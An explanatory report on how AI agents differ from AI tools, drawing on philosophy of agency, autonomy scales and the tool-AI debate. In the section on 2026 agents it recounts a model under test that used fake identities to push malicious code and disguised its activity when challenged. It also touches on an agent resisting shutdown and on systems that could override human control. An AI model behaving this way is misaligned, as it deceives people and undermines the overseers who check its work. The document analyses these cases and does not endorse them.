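# How AI agents differ from AI tools, and what the difference means for social norms

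## What "AI tool" and "AI agent" refer to

An AI tool is an artificial intelligence system that performs a set function when a person invokes it and then stops, as a spelling checker does. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal without an instruction for each step. For example, a customer-service program that reads a complaint, looks up the order, issues a refund and closes the ticket is an agent if it works out those steps as it goes rather than following a script. The distinction began in software design and later became important in the debate over AI safety. It also bears on social life, because an agent that acts among people day after day without being prompted might change what they expect of one another, and might do so differently from a tool.

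### Language models and the agent loop

Most current agents get their words and decisions from a language model, a neural network (a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) that has learned to predict text. Given the start of a document, the model returns a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. Ordinary software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this a few hundred times produces an email. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) says that the model is trained both to predict how truncated texts continue and to give answers that human raters like. Training on the raters' preferences does much to make a text predictor behave like a helpful assistant.

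A language model on its own only returns text. It cannot open a file or send a message, and it keeps no record of earlier requests, so a chat product has to resend the earlier conversation each time. An agent needs a program around the model, which engineers call a harness or scaffold. The software developer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" (*I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, 2025). "Tools" here means other software that the model can call on, such as a search engine or a calendar, rather than the AI tools that this report contrasts with AI agents.

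Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. In the observing step, the harness sends the model the request, the error message and a list of available actions, which are reading a file, changing a file and running the tests. The model decides by returning text that requests one of these actions, such as opening the file mentioned in the error message. The harness acts by opening the file and adding its contents to the text. The model runs again on the longer text and requests an edit, then a test run to check whether the edit worked. The cycle repeats until the test passes, the model hands the problem back to the user, or the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The guide calls checking crucial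 because an agent needs real results from its surroundings to assess its progress. It also warns that errors can compound over a long run.

The growing text serves as the agent's short-term memory. For long-term memory, the developer can add another action that lets the agent write notes to a file and read them in a later session, which Willison thinks is the most promising approach. The notes can change how the agent behaves even if the numbers inside the model stay the same.

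Anthropic distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the steps in advance, such as writing marketing copy, checking it, and translating it. A workflow may call a language model at every step without ever letting it choose the next one. So whether a product is a tool or an agent also depends on the code around the model and the permissions someone gave it. The same model can correct one sentence for one user and run a week's correspondence for another.

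### A word with too many meanings

Outside engineering, "agent" covers far more. Willison once asked people on Twitter for definitions and got 211, which he sorted into 13 groups with the help of a language model. OpenAI alone has used the word for several things. In March 2025 it released a software kit for building loops of the kind just described, and in July a feature that operates a web browser. In October it applied the word in press material to any system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user". Business managers often mean a replacement for a member of staff. Willison likes that usage least because software, unlike a person, cannot answer for its mistakes. The word is used for everything from products that answer one prompt with one reply to systems that work for days and consult a person only when they get stuck.

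*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) compares two papers about "agents" from the same AI conference. One describes a hierarchy of language models that make medical decisions together, and the other describes programs that learn hide-and-seek and treasure hunting by trial and error. If both are agents, a benchmark for "agents" may measure almost anything. Bent expects the confusion to reach policy, because people who write rules borrow whatever definition is available. Some researchers would rather leave the term loosely defined, because they fear that a strict definition would exclude useful work.

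Bent would reserve the word "agent" for systems that meet three conditions. The system must make a lasting and measurable difference to its environment, pursue objectives through several planned steps, and keep an up-to-date picture of its situation from one interaction to the next. Systems that meet all three can still differ in degree, for instance in how much they learn. A personal assistant that remembers its user's preferences, keeps the calendar, books travel and makes calls qualifies. So does a robot vacuum cleaner, which hardly learns at all but stores a map of the rooms, returns to its charger and leaves the floor cleaner. Simple chatbots don't qualify, and even a fluent one may leave behind only text, so the test has little to do with intelligence.

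The memory condition is harder to apply. A coding agent that keeps no memory between sessions is an agent by Willison's definition but, on a strict reading, not by Bent's. A chatbot that runs four web searches before recommending a restaurant also fits Willison's loop definition, though the exchange looks to the user like a question and an answer.

Agents have become ordinary work equipment. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the share of projects on GitHub, a site where programmers keep and share code, with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its own agent, Claude Code, were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it. The accompanying analysis covers about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Its opening lines refer to Claude Code as both an "agent" and a "tool". Both words can be accurate, since a product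 can be an agent in how it works and a tool in what its owner uses it for. In late 2026, engineers have a workable definition and the public has several loose ones, but a product's label is a poor guide to who picks the next step, what the system remembers and what it is allowed to access.

### From software agents to the "tool AI" debate

The contrast between tools and agents is much older than language models. In a 1984 interview that Willison reproduces, Steve Jobs of Apple called the computers of the day tools, or "responders", that did what people asked. He said computers would next become agents, as if a little person inside the box had begun to anticipate what you want. He expected this stage to mature in the late 1980s or early 1990s.

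Researchers did take up the word in those years, though most of the programs they built were far more modest. Bent's history of the term treats as central the work of Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who in 1995 distinguished a weak notion of agency from a strong one. Under the weak notion, a program had to operate by itself, interact with other agents, respond to its surroundings in good time and take some initiative. The strong notion added properties that people usually reserve for minds, such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings already feared that "agent" might become a "noise term". Four years later, a textbook reported general agreement on only one point, that autonomy was central.

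In AI safety, the argument was instead about whether anyone needs to build powerful agents at all. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised this question in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, which researched the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. The relevant passage appears in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. In his account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the available data. A tool then displays the result, along with the alternatives and their likely effects, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it scores the possible routes and shows the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate calculating from executing in nearly all software, so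 even a very capable AI could run in "tool mode". Such an AI, he argued, would not try to trick anyone, because it would not be trying to get its advice accepted.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, disagreed. He had argued in an earlier essay, which Karnofsky quotes and finds vague, that even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, including what to look up and which of countless possible answers to pick. His reply to Karnofsky focused on the step where a tool displays its results. A chess computer chooses a move by searching through more positions than anyone could read, so a tool has to select a short explanation by some standard. If that standard rewards explanations that leave the user content or convinced, a misleading one can score well. He also denied that software naturally advises rather than acts, since a car's stability control,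 for example, makes corrections without waiting for the driver to agree.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen moved the dispute from safety to competition. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no software improvement can make the system more than twice as fast, and a competitor who removes the overseer gains the advantage. Branwen also argues that agents should turn out more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to examine and when to consult other software learns more from the same effort. Since an agent can still just answer questions, it should never do worse than a tool, as long as it has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

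Gwern also used Google Maps to argue that a system that never acts can still change collective behavior if enough people act on what it displays. The program only lists routes, but so many drivers follow them that traffic across a city changes, sometimes for the worse.

Karnofsky's expectation held for a while. The first widely used language models had very general abilities but did nothing until someone typed a prompt. Developers then put such models into loops because customers wanted tasks done, rather than advice on how to do them. Gwern had predicted roughly this.

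Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has since revived the case for building AI without agency. He and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that forms theories to explain its data and answers questions with probabilities, but has no goals to pursue in the world. They concede that it could easily be turned into an agent. Someone could ask it how to reach a goal, act on the answer, report what happened and ask again, which is the same loop the coding agent uses.

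Agency might also arise within the model itself, in which case removing the loop would not guarantee a mere tool. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue that a model trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives, and that a model rewarded for pleasing raters comes under pressure to steer people instead of simply answering them. Their alternative never rewards a prediction for its consequences, and it puts any agency the system needs in separate code that people can audit. It is still a design, with a safety proof that rests on assumptions about training and a data-preparation stage that exists only as a set of requirements. To develop AI of this kind, Bengio set up an organization called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, and philanthropists gave it $40 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the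 work as still under way in November 2026.

### Three email assistants

A hypothetical office of forty people uses three email assistants. Assistant A marks spelling errors, such as "recieve", as an employee types, and does nothing else to the message. Assistant B drafts a reply when an employee presses a button. The employee can rewrite the draft, send it immediately or leave it for later, and B stores nothing from the exchange.

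Assistant C watches the inbox. It keeps notes on correspondents, such as that the head of accounts answers within the hour and that a colleague in design dislikes messages after six. It decides when a reply is due, writes it, sends it under the employee's name and adjusts to the recipient's reaction. If the designer writes back "no rush on these", C waits longer next time.

B and C could run on the same language model. In Karnofsky's terms, B displays and C executes, and C also meets Bent's three conditions. B would be harder to classify if it were allowed to search old messages before drafting, because it too would then run a short loop, although the employee would still start it and decide whether to send anything.

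The office has an unwritten rule about how soon colleagues should reply to each other, such as by the end of the next working day. This is a social norm, meaning that people follow it because they expect others to follow it and to approve of doing so. A newcomer learns it by seeing how long others take to reply and what happens to someone who is slow.

A saves a few seconds on each message and probably doesn't change the norm. B removes much of the work of answering, and if most of the forty reply sooner because of it, a next-day answer may begin to look late. C determines when the reply is sent, and colleagues who don't know about C may read the timing as a sign of how the employee regards them. Their reactions then alter what C does next. This may be only a faster version of B's effect, or C may affect the norm in a way that A and B do not.

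## What makes a system an agent

Engineers call Assistant C an agent because it decides for itself when to read the inbox, wait, write and adjust. Many philosophers would say that C does not act in the sense that agency requires. On their view, when C sends a reply at ten past nine, the reply is an event in the office but not an action by C, though the employee who switched C on may have acted. If these philosophers are right, C is just an elaborate tool, and the people who built and installed it bring about any change in the office's rule about replies.

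### The case for a threshold

A threshold account of agency holds that something is an agent only if it meets a fixed set of conditions, usually including intentions or consciousness. The best-known version goes back to the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. Anscombe argued in 1957 that an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask "Why?" and expect the person's reasons in reply. Davidson then explained a reason as a favorable attitude towards some outcome, paired with a belief that the action will help bring it about. For example, an employee sends a designer a reminder because she wants some sketches and believes the reminder will produce them. In Davidson's view, her desire and belief both make sense of the reminder and cause it.

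Several writers have applied this line of thought to machines, and *Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) collects the main examples. Kenneth Himma defines an agent as something whose beliefs, desires or intentions can directly cause what it does, and he thinks agency presupposes consciousness. Philip Brey ties action to rational thought and self-interested judgment. Carissa Véliz argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not conscious. She does not count their ability to run without help as evidence of agency, because tornadoes also move unaided.

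The best argument for a threshold is that without intentions there is behavior but no action. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) illustrates the difference with a person who reaches for a bicycle and a person whom the wind pushes towards it. Both may end up in the same place, but only the first did something to get there. A theory that drops intentions has to explain the difference another way, and engineers often don't try. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook lists thermostats, airplanes, dogs and countries as agents. Under a definition that broad, assistant A, the spelling checker, is also an agent, so the word no longer distinguishes it from assistant C.

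It is less clear that the threshold excludes C. C has a note that the head of accounts answers within the hour, which is at least something like a belief, and it works towards an inbox with no overdue replies, which is something like a desire. The philosopher Christian List, whose view Fourie (2026) summarizes in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, requires little more than that. For List, an intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and a capacity to interact with its surroundings on that basis. Firms and courts are agents by this definition. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that language models are autonomous agents, but they admit that anyone who thinks of the mind as information processing will find it hard to exclude ChatGPT. So a threshold of beliefs and desires rules out current machines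 only if having beliefs and desires takes something more, such as the consciousness that Himma requires, and nobody yet has a theory of consciousness that could settle whether machines have it.

### Agency in degrees

Symons and Abumusab, philosophers at the University of Kansas, would drop the threshold. On their account, agency comes in several dimensions and degrees, and a system can have a good deal of one kind and none of another. Part of their argument is that a strict set of conditions risks excluding some familiar cases. A small child grabs a toy because she wants to play with it, without understanding the consequences, and a chimpanzee may do the same. Some people with neurological disabilities form intentions and act on them without fully grasping the consequences. These cases count against Brey's demand for rational thought more than against Anscombe or Davidson, though, since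 the child and the chimpanzee plainly want something.

Symons and Abumusab object to a yes-or-no test mainly for a practical reason. They think it makes it harder for people who study the ethics of technology to work out who is to blame when a machine does harm. They discuss a car's anti-lock brakes. Sensors report the speed of each wheel to a control module. When a wheel is about to lock, the module signals a hydraulic unit to rapidly apply and release the brake pressure, so that the car doesn't skid and the driver can still steer. This happens too fast for the driver to notice. The brakes extend her agency because she pressed the pedal, but she can't be morally responsible for what the module did within a fraction of a second.

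If a Tesla crashes on autopilot, an investigator has to separate what the software did from what the driver did before dividing the blame between the driver and the developers. How much the software can do also depends on where it is, so a car that drives well on a Midwestern interstate may struggle in Boston or Bucharest. When an ambulance comes down a narrow street in Lisbon, pedestrians may expect a car to pull partly onto the sidewalk, which might alarm people in San Francisco. Software that steers superbly but doesn't adjust to such local expectations has plenty of spatial and temporal agency but very little social agency.

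A defender of the threshold can accept every detail of the brakes and Tesla cases. They show that anyone assigning blame needs a detailed account of what each part of a system contributed, but not that those contributions were actions. Investigators can work out which bolt failed in a collapsed bridge without calling the bolt an agent. A definition can also be correct even if it is inconvenient for ethicists.

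A better argument for a less demanding notion of agency doesn't involve blame. It compares a cloud with a gliding bird, both of which drift on the wind. The cloud goes wherever its physical makeup and the surrounding air take it, while the bird is carried mostly by the wind but makes small movements that change its path. This difference is real, and we can describe it without settling whether the bird has reasons.

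### Three conditions for minimal agency

The gliding bird example comes from *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009). They reviewed definitions from robotics, biology and AI and found that these share a core idea, that an agent acts on its own in a particular setting and has goals or norms to act by. They derived three conditions from this idea, which are each necessary and together sufficient for agency.

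To meet the individuality condition, a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A living cell does this by producing and repairing its own membrane. A desk, a pen, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. Barandiaran and colleagues require a self-made boundary because otherwise every agent would need an observer to pick it out, and that observer would need another. They say robots usually count as individuals only in a borrowed sense, because their parts hold together and a designer finds the whole useful.

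Interactional asymmetry means that the system is an active source of what goes on between it and its environment. Barandiaran and colleagues first considered measuring this by energy, but a gliding bird spends very little. They then considered statistics that show whose changes tend to come first. That fails for someone who dives off a cliff, because apart from a split second at the start the dive looks much like an accidental fall. They settled on a weaker idea, that an agent changes the terms of the interaction. In their notation, S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment, and each changes in a way that depends on both:

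dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Q stands for the conditions under which the two interact, such as the solid rock under the diver's feet. So far the equations treat agent and environment alike. One more line breaks the symmetry:

Δp = H_T(S)

Here p is a subset of the conditions in Q, and the agent's own state changes these conditions for a limited time T. For example, a diver goes from standing to free fall with a few muscle movements. Gravity then causes nearly all of the motion, but the diver created the conditions for the fall. An agent changes such conditions repeatedly, which the environment typically doesn't do.

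Normativity requires the system to regulate its interactions by a goal or norm, so that it can succeed or fail. A planet does not meet this condition, because it cannot fail to follow the law of gravity. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from her own body, but they are not actions because they serve no goal of hers. Barandiaran and colleagues also require the norm to belong to the system. A bacterium needs sugar to maintain the chemistry that produces it, so finding sugar is good for the bacterium whatever an observer may think. They call this constant need to do something to keep existing "precariousness". The table shows how they judge five cases.

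| Case | Individuality | Interactional asymmetry | Normativity | Agent in this case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

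None of the conditions mentions intentions or consciousness. As Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, they also don't require the system to be alive, so a machine could in principle qualify. But a system that misses any one of them is not an agent, so together they set a threshold, though one low enough for a bacterium to meet. This makes them slightly awkward support for Symons and Abumusab's argument that agency comes in degrees.

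### Whether built-in rules count

Symons and Abumusab argue that chatbots meet all three conditions. They consider a chatbot at least minimally an individual because a conversation needs distinguishable parties, and it would be implausible to deny that people ever really converse with chatbots. A chatbot also shapes the exchange according to its own internal constraints, which they count as interactional asymmetry. For normativity, they cite built-in rules, such as the 23 rules for ethical conversation in Sparrow, a chatbot from the AI company DeepMind. They conclude that chatbots have minimal social agency, the capacity to act on people and their relations through conversation, although chatbots lack much of what an adult human has.

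Barandiaran, who helped write the conditions, and Almendros reach the opposite conclusion. They have trouble identifying an individual, because a language model is a set of fixed mathematical operations on a text, the hardware is unaffected by what it processes, and people have to keep the system running. Their answer on interactional asymmetry is mixed. The model only responds to prompts, but each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next, so it has some influence over what it produces next. They conclude that the model fails the normativity condition, because developers chose the error measure used to train it and a bad answer doesn't threaten its existence. It can often identify its mistakes when asked but, they say, never does so otherwise.

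Barandiaran and Almendros don't think this makes language models trivial. The models are trained on human writing, which is full of purposes, so their output has the structure of purposeful action, and people can have what feels like a genuine dialogue with them. They call ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can carry on a conversation and complete tasks without any purposes of its own.

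The two pairs disagree only in part, since one claims minimal agency in conversation and the other denies autonomous agency. Both use the same three conditions, but the wording of the one about norms matters. In Symons and Abumusab's restatement, an agent must regulate its activity "in relation to certain norms or rules". In the original table, the system must generate the norm itself. DeepMind wrote Sparrow's rules, so they don't meet the condition as originally worded.

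Where a rule came from can't by itself settle whether the system following it is an agent, though. People get most of their norms from others, including the one about answering by the end of the next working day, and they still act on them. Barandiaran and colleagues allowed for this in 2009. A social norm may start outside the individual, they wrote, but it is the individual who internalizes it, acts on it and succeeds or fails, and the outcome has some effect on that individual.

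The disagreement is therefore about how failure affects the system. An employee who takes a week to answer feels awkward or loses a colleague's goodwill. A bacterium that swims away from sugar starves. If Sparrow breaks one of its rules, DeepMind has a problem, but it is hard to see what Sparrow has lost. A built-in rule could become a system's own norm if breaking it mattered to the system, but nothing in Symons and Abumusab's account shows that it does. They therefore can't claim that chatbots meet the 2009 conditions as originally intended, though they could still defend minimal social agency by basing it on conversation alone.

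### The agents of 2026

Barandiaran and Almendros wrote mainly about chatbots, and parts of their argument are now out of date. They described a model that has no internal state and does nothing until prompted. But an agent that works for days keeps its state in files, and its harness prompts it again after every step. The coding agent described earlier also finds its own mistakes by running tests. Barandiaran and Almendros anticipated some of this. They list five ways developers turn models into agents: extra memory, planning, self-evaluation, the use of other software, and interaction among several agents. They also accept that these additions bring a system closer to interactional asymmetry.

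Fourie describes an incident from 2026, when the AI Security Institute, a British government body, was running cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5, an unreleased Anthropic model. To reach its goal in the test, the model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, created several fake identities and tried to trick one of the maintainers into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It would be strange to call this passively reacting to a prompt.

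The working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025, updated July 2026) observes that people still specify most of the goals of AI systems. A passenger names the destination or an engineer names the task, and the system chooses subgoals and plans. Chai and Railton don't think agency requires final goals to be set from outside, since humans and other animals revise their own.

Even an agent that resisted being switched off might not have a norm of its own in the 2009 sense. It could be preserving itself because it can't finish its task while it is off, whereas a bacterium has no further task for its survival to serve. Software does face a faint counterpart of survival, which Crook mentions in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*. A recommender system, such as the software that picks videos for viewers on YouTube, has to perform well enough to remain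 in use. But the company decides whether to keep it, and the software does not maintain the conditions for its own existence.

It is also still hard to say what counts as the individual. If the office replaces the language model inside C but keeps the notes, colleagues might notice no difference. If the office keeps the model and deletes the notes, C is the same software but has forgotten everyone. Unlike C, a cell doesn't depend on an owner to decide which of its parts to keep.

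The agents of 2026 have thus come much closer to interactional asymmetry, but hardly any closer to having norms of their own. Barandiaran still requires such norms. His *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) grounds agency in systems that maintain themselves, where norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. The lack of such norms may matter less for the office's reply rule than it does to him, because C can keep to a reply time that somebody else chose, and colleagues may still adjust to it.

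### Easier tests and longer lists

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) proposes criteria for agency that do not specify who sets the norms. An agent must be interactive, meaning it responds to a stimulus by changing its state; autonomous, meaning it can also change its state without a stimulus; and adaptable, meaning it can change the rules by which its state changes. Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to examine.

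That choice can matter for C, which may be an agent at the level of a colleague who sees only its emails but not at the level of an engineer who reads its code. The colleague may find that C writes without prompting. The engineer might discover that a timer wakes C every ten minutes, so that what looked like initiative was a response to a signal. Similarly, once C has noted that the designer is in no rush, the colleague could say that C now follows a different rule, while the engineer could reply that the rule has always been to read the notes and act on them.

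Symons and Abumusab treat these criteria as similar, but not identical, to the 2009 conditions. For instance, they pair autonomy with individuality, and adaptability with normativity. The second pairing is loose, because a program can rewrite its own rules without having anything at stake in them.

Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, prefer a longer list and no pass mark. They name seven capacities:

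- representation, or detecting and representing the surroundings, the system's own state and its options
- goal-directedness, or having goals and using resources to reach them
- expectation, or estimating the value of each option
- decision-making, or selecting and starting a behavior on that basis
- planning and self-monitoring, or carrying out a sequence of actions over time
- learning, or revising expectations when the results differ from them
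- autonomy, or doing all of this more or less without outside control

A system's "agential profile" records how much of each capacity it has. A sponge larva has a low profile. It can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and find a spot on a reef to settle, but it can't plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the dust has a roughly similar profile. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either an agent. They don't count a grain of sand in a current as one, even if it happens to move in the same pattern, because the sand isn't using anything to accomplish a task. Assistant B would have an uneven profile, since it represents the email thread well but makes no plans beyond the draft and never starts by itself. Assistant C scores higher on planning, learning and autonomy. Goal-directedness can look much the same in both assistants, and how to measure it is a separate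 problem.

Crook uses eight dimensions, adding some for a system's body, coherence and ability to reflect on its own goals. He estimates that a video recommender scores high on pursuing a goal, low to moderate on autonomy, because it acts only when a user does something, and very low on reflection and embodiment. He concludes that modern AI systems are neither traditional tools nor full-blown agents. That seems a fair description, but he says the scores are rough, and a different list of dimensions would produce a different profile. A profile also doesn't determine whether a system has enough agency for a given purpose.

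In *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, a follow-up to his work with Symons, AbuMusab argues that the capacity to converse is enough for social agency. A system has this capacity if it gives coherent and relevant replies, copes with unforeseen turns in the conversation for a reasonable length of time, and succeeds often enough, which he puts at around 70 percent. Chatbots that offer a menu or follow fixed if-then rules don't meet this standard. Neither does a factory robot arm, which may be an agent but not a social one.

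AbuMusab argues that conversation doesn't need a humanlike mind, and cites tests of whether models understand hints. For example, John asks Jane if she is coming to the party, and she says she has to babysit. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, interpreted such replies correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with 86 to 92 percent for people. The result supports his claim only if GPT-4 lacks beliefs about what Jane means, and he says he is agnostic about that. It does show that researchers can observe an impressive conversational ability without knowing whether the model has such beliefs.

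AbuMusab's test classifies some systems differently from the engineers' distinction between tools and agents. A chatbot that responds only when someone writes to it, and stops after each reply, works like an AI tool but still counts as a social agent. An AI agent that sorts files overnight without communicating with anyone is not a social agent. C is an agent in both senses because it chooses its own steps and takes part in exchanges with the people whose expectations make up the reply norm.

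### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, think the search for the right list of criteria is a mistake. They draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology, where many researchers treat agency as something that people attribute to one another in particular settings. On this view, a system does not contain an amount of agency that could be measured. They criticize Symons and Abumusab's graded account because, however sensitive to context it may be, it still makes agency something that an individual entity has.

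According to Timaite and Castelle, the lists leave out accountability. The two researchers use a two-part scheme from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. The first part, flexibility, covers controlling one's behavior, designing it to accomplish something and anticipating how others will react. The second, accountability, covers being open to praise and blame, having a right to do something and having a duty to do it. They apply the scheme to six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research. All six include control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any element of accountability, and that element is duty.

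They suggest that people who use AI agents ask whether they would blame the agent for a failure, whether it could truly answer for what it did, and whether they would give it a gift and expect one in return. If these questions sound absurd, they argue, the system has little agency in the sense that matters socially. They also see a motive for pretending otherwise, because a company that persuades the public that its product is an agent may be able to shift the blame for accidents onto it. They call this "agency washing". They would rather have regulators grant and revoke licenses for limited kinds of agency, as California has done with self-driving cars.

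Symons and Abumusab reject the idea that a chatbot's status could depend on how people perceive it or relate to it, since people see agency almost everywhere. This is a good argument against settling the matter by asking users. It works less well against Timaite and Castelle, whose examples include public arrangements, such as licenses and liability, that one user's impression can't create. The weak point in Timaite and Castelle's own position is that half of the scheme they adopt describes what a system can do, and regulators look at exactly those abilities before they let a car onto the road. So the capacities on the other lists still matter, although they don't decide who has to answer for the result.

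Timaite and Castelle also say that blaming a model is pointless because it doesn't keep learning. That argument is weaker for agents that keep long-term notes. If the designer complains that C is too pushy, C may wait longer next time, and changing behavior is part of the purpose of blame. But if she wants an apology, she will probably go to the employee.

### Moral agency, legal agency and consciousness

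Something can be an agent without deserving blame. Infants and many animals act, but people don't normally hold them morally responsible. AbuMusab treats agency as necessary but not sufficient for moral agency, and most of the writers discussed here would agree. Floridi and Sanders, unusually, also separate moral agency from responsibility. In what they call "mind-less morality", a system is evil if any of its actions crosses a set threshold, even if it has no mental states and nobody could sensibly hold it responsible.

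Fourie classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. Three are conventional: the adult as a moral agent, the competent adult who signs contracts, and the corporation as a legal agent. Three are contested, including the idea that a whole nation can bear moral responsibility. The remaining two, individual non-human agency in morality and in law, are controversial, and a single AI system would fall under them.

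Fourie also distinguishes legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties, from legal agency, the capacity to create them through one's own actions. A newborn has legal personhood but not legal agency. Fourie suggests that the law may eventually have to consider some legal agency for highly capable AI systems whose behavior nobody can trace to a particular human decision. This legal agency would add to the responsibility of developers and owners, not replace it. Timaite and Castelle worry that legal personhood for AI would help companies escape liability. Fourie admits that it is unclear what a penalty for such a system would consist of.

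Only some threshold accounts of agency require consciousness. A bacterium meets the 2009 conditions whether or not it feels anything. Consciousness is also not enough to make someone the agent of what happens. A hospital patient may be wide awake and glad of a nurse's help, but while the nurse is looking after her, she is being acted on rather than acting. Barandiaran and Almendros make this point with a similar example.

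## Autonomy and goal-directed behaviour

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and starts its own steps instead of waiting for instructions. Assistant C is more autonomous than Assistant B, but it is less clear whether C is also more goal-directed.

### Automation, independence and capability

A dishwasher is automatic but has almost no autonomy, because it runs unattended through a cycle that an engineer fixed and never selects a step. An out-of-office program works the same way. C may send no more emails than that program does, but it decides which messages need an answer and when.

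Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), uses "autonomy" in another sense. They say a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than on what it has perceived and learned. C would have little autonomy of this kind if its maker had programmed every waiting time, and more if it had learned them from colleagues' reactions. A system can therefore be independent of its user or its developer without being independent of both. C may send forty replies a day without consulting the employee, while the company that makes it sets the tone, the sending hours and the list of permitted actions.

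Capability is distinct from autonomy. A chess program can beat every human player and still do nothing until someone starts a game. A simple robot vacuum cleaner can only clean floors, but it may start by itself every morning.

### Five levels of control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues rank systems on five levels by how much the model controls the steps a program takes. They work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, whose earlier post *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025) lists what the developer still controls at each level.

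The simple processor is the lowest level. The program sends text to the model and displays whatever comes back, and the model has no effect on what the program does next. B is at this level because the draft appears on the screen and the employee takes over.

A router lets the model choose between paths the developer has written. For example, the model labels an incoming message a complaint or an invoice, and the developer has already decided what happens to each.

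With a tool call, the model also determines how the program carries out a function, for example by picking the calendar search and filling in "Thursday afternoon". The developer still controls which functions exist and when the program uses one.

In a multi-step agent, the model decides after each step whether to search again, write to somebody or stop. The developer controls only which functions are available. C is at this level, as is any system built on the agent loop.

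A fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code, so the list of functions no longer limits it. If C had no function for writing to all forty employees at once, it could program one. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should build such systems, because people face more risk as they give up more control, and an agent that can run any code it likes could override human control. They think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

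The top level of this scale is dated because coding agents now routinely write and run code, often in a closed-off environment where a user has to approve certain commands. Mitchell and colleagues reserve "fully autonomous" for systems whose code goes beyond predefined constraints, so many coding agents would not qualify. Under that definition, the constraints matter more than the ability to write code.

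The scale also leaves out who starts the work. An agent that takes thirty steps at an employee's request gets the same rank as C, which starts by itself when a message arrives. Mitchell and colleagues list this separately as "proactivity". Who starts the work matters a good deal for the office's reply rule, because colleagues notice when a reply arrives.

### Autonomy is not reach

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade AI agents from 0 to 5 on autonomy and three other dimensions. Their autonomy levels adapt a scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. At level 0, a system can do only what its principal (the person or group it works for) dictates. At level 3, it does most things alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions, and at level 5 it needs no oversight.

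Efficacy is the power to affect an environment. It depends on how much the system can change and on whether it acts in a simulation, through people or directly on physical objects. A system with slight power over physical objects and one with moderate power that works through people both get a grade of 3.

Goal complexity runs from a single goal that the system pursues directly, through goals it must break into parts and balance, to goals it generates itself. Generality runs from one task to everything the human mind can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded four systems, including AlphaGo (a program that plays the board game Go) and Waymo's self-driving car.

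| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo chooses its moves without help but affects nothing except a game. ChatGPT-3.5 has less autonomy but more efficacy, because its answers can influence what people think and decide. So a system that acts only when prompted can have more social influence than one that acts on its own.

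The grades are rough, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the efficacy levels as a first heuristic. Their categories of environment also fit C poorly. In their sense, an AI acts through people if a person has to turn its output into an effect. B's drafts work this way. C sends its own mail, but it can change the reply rule only if colleagues read that mail and react. So even a very autonomous system works through people when it affects social norms.

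### How long agents run unattended

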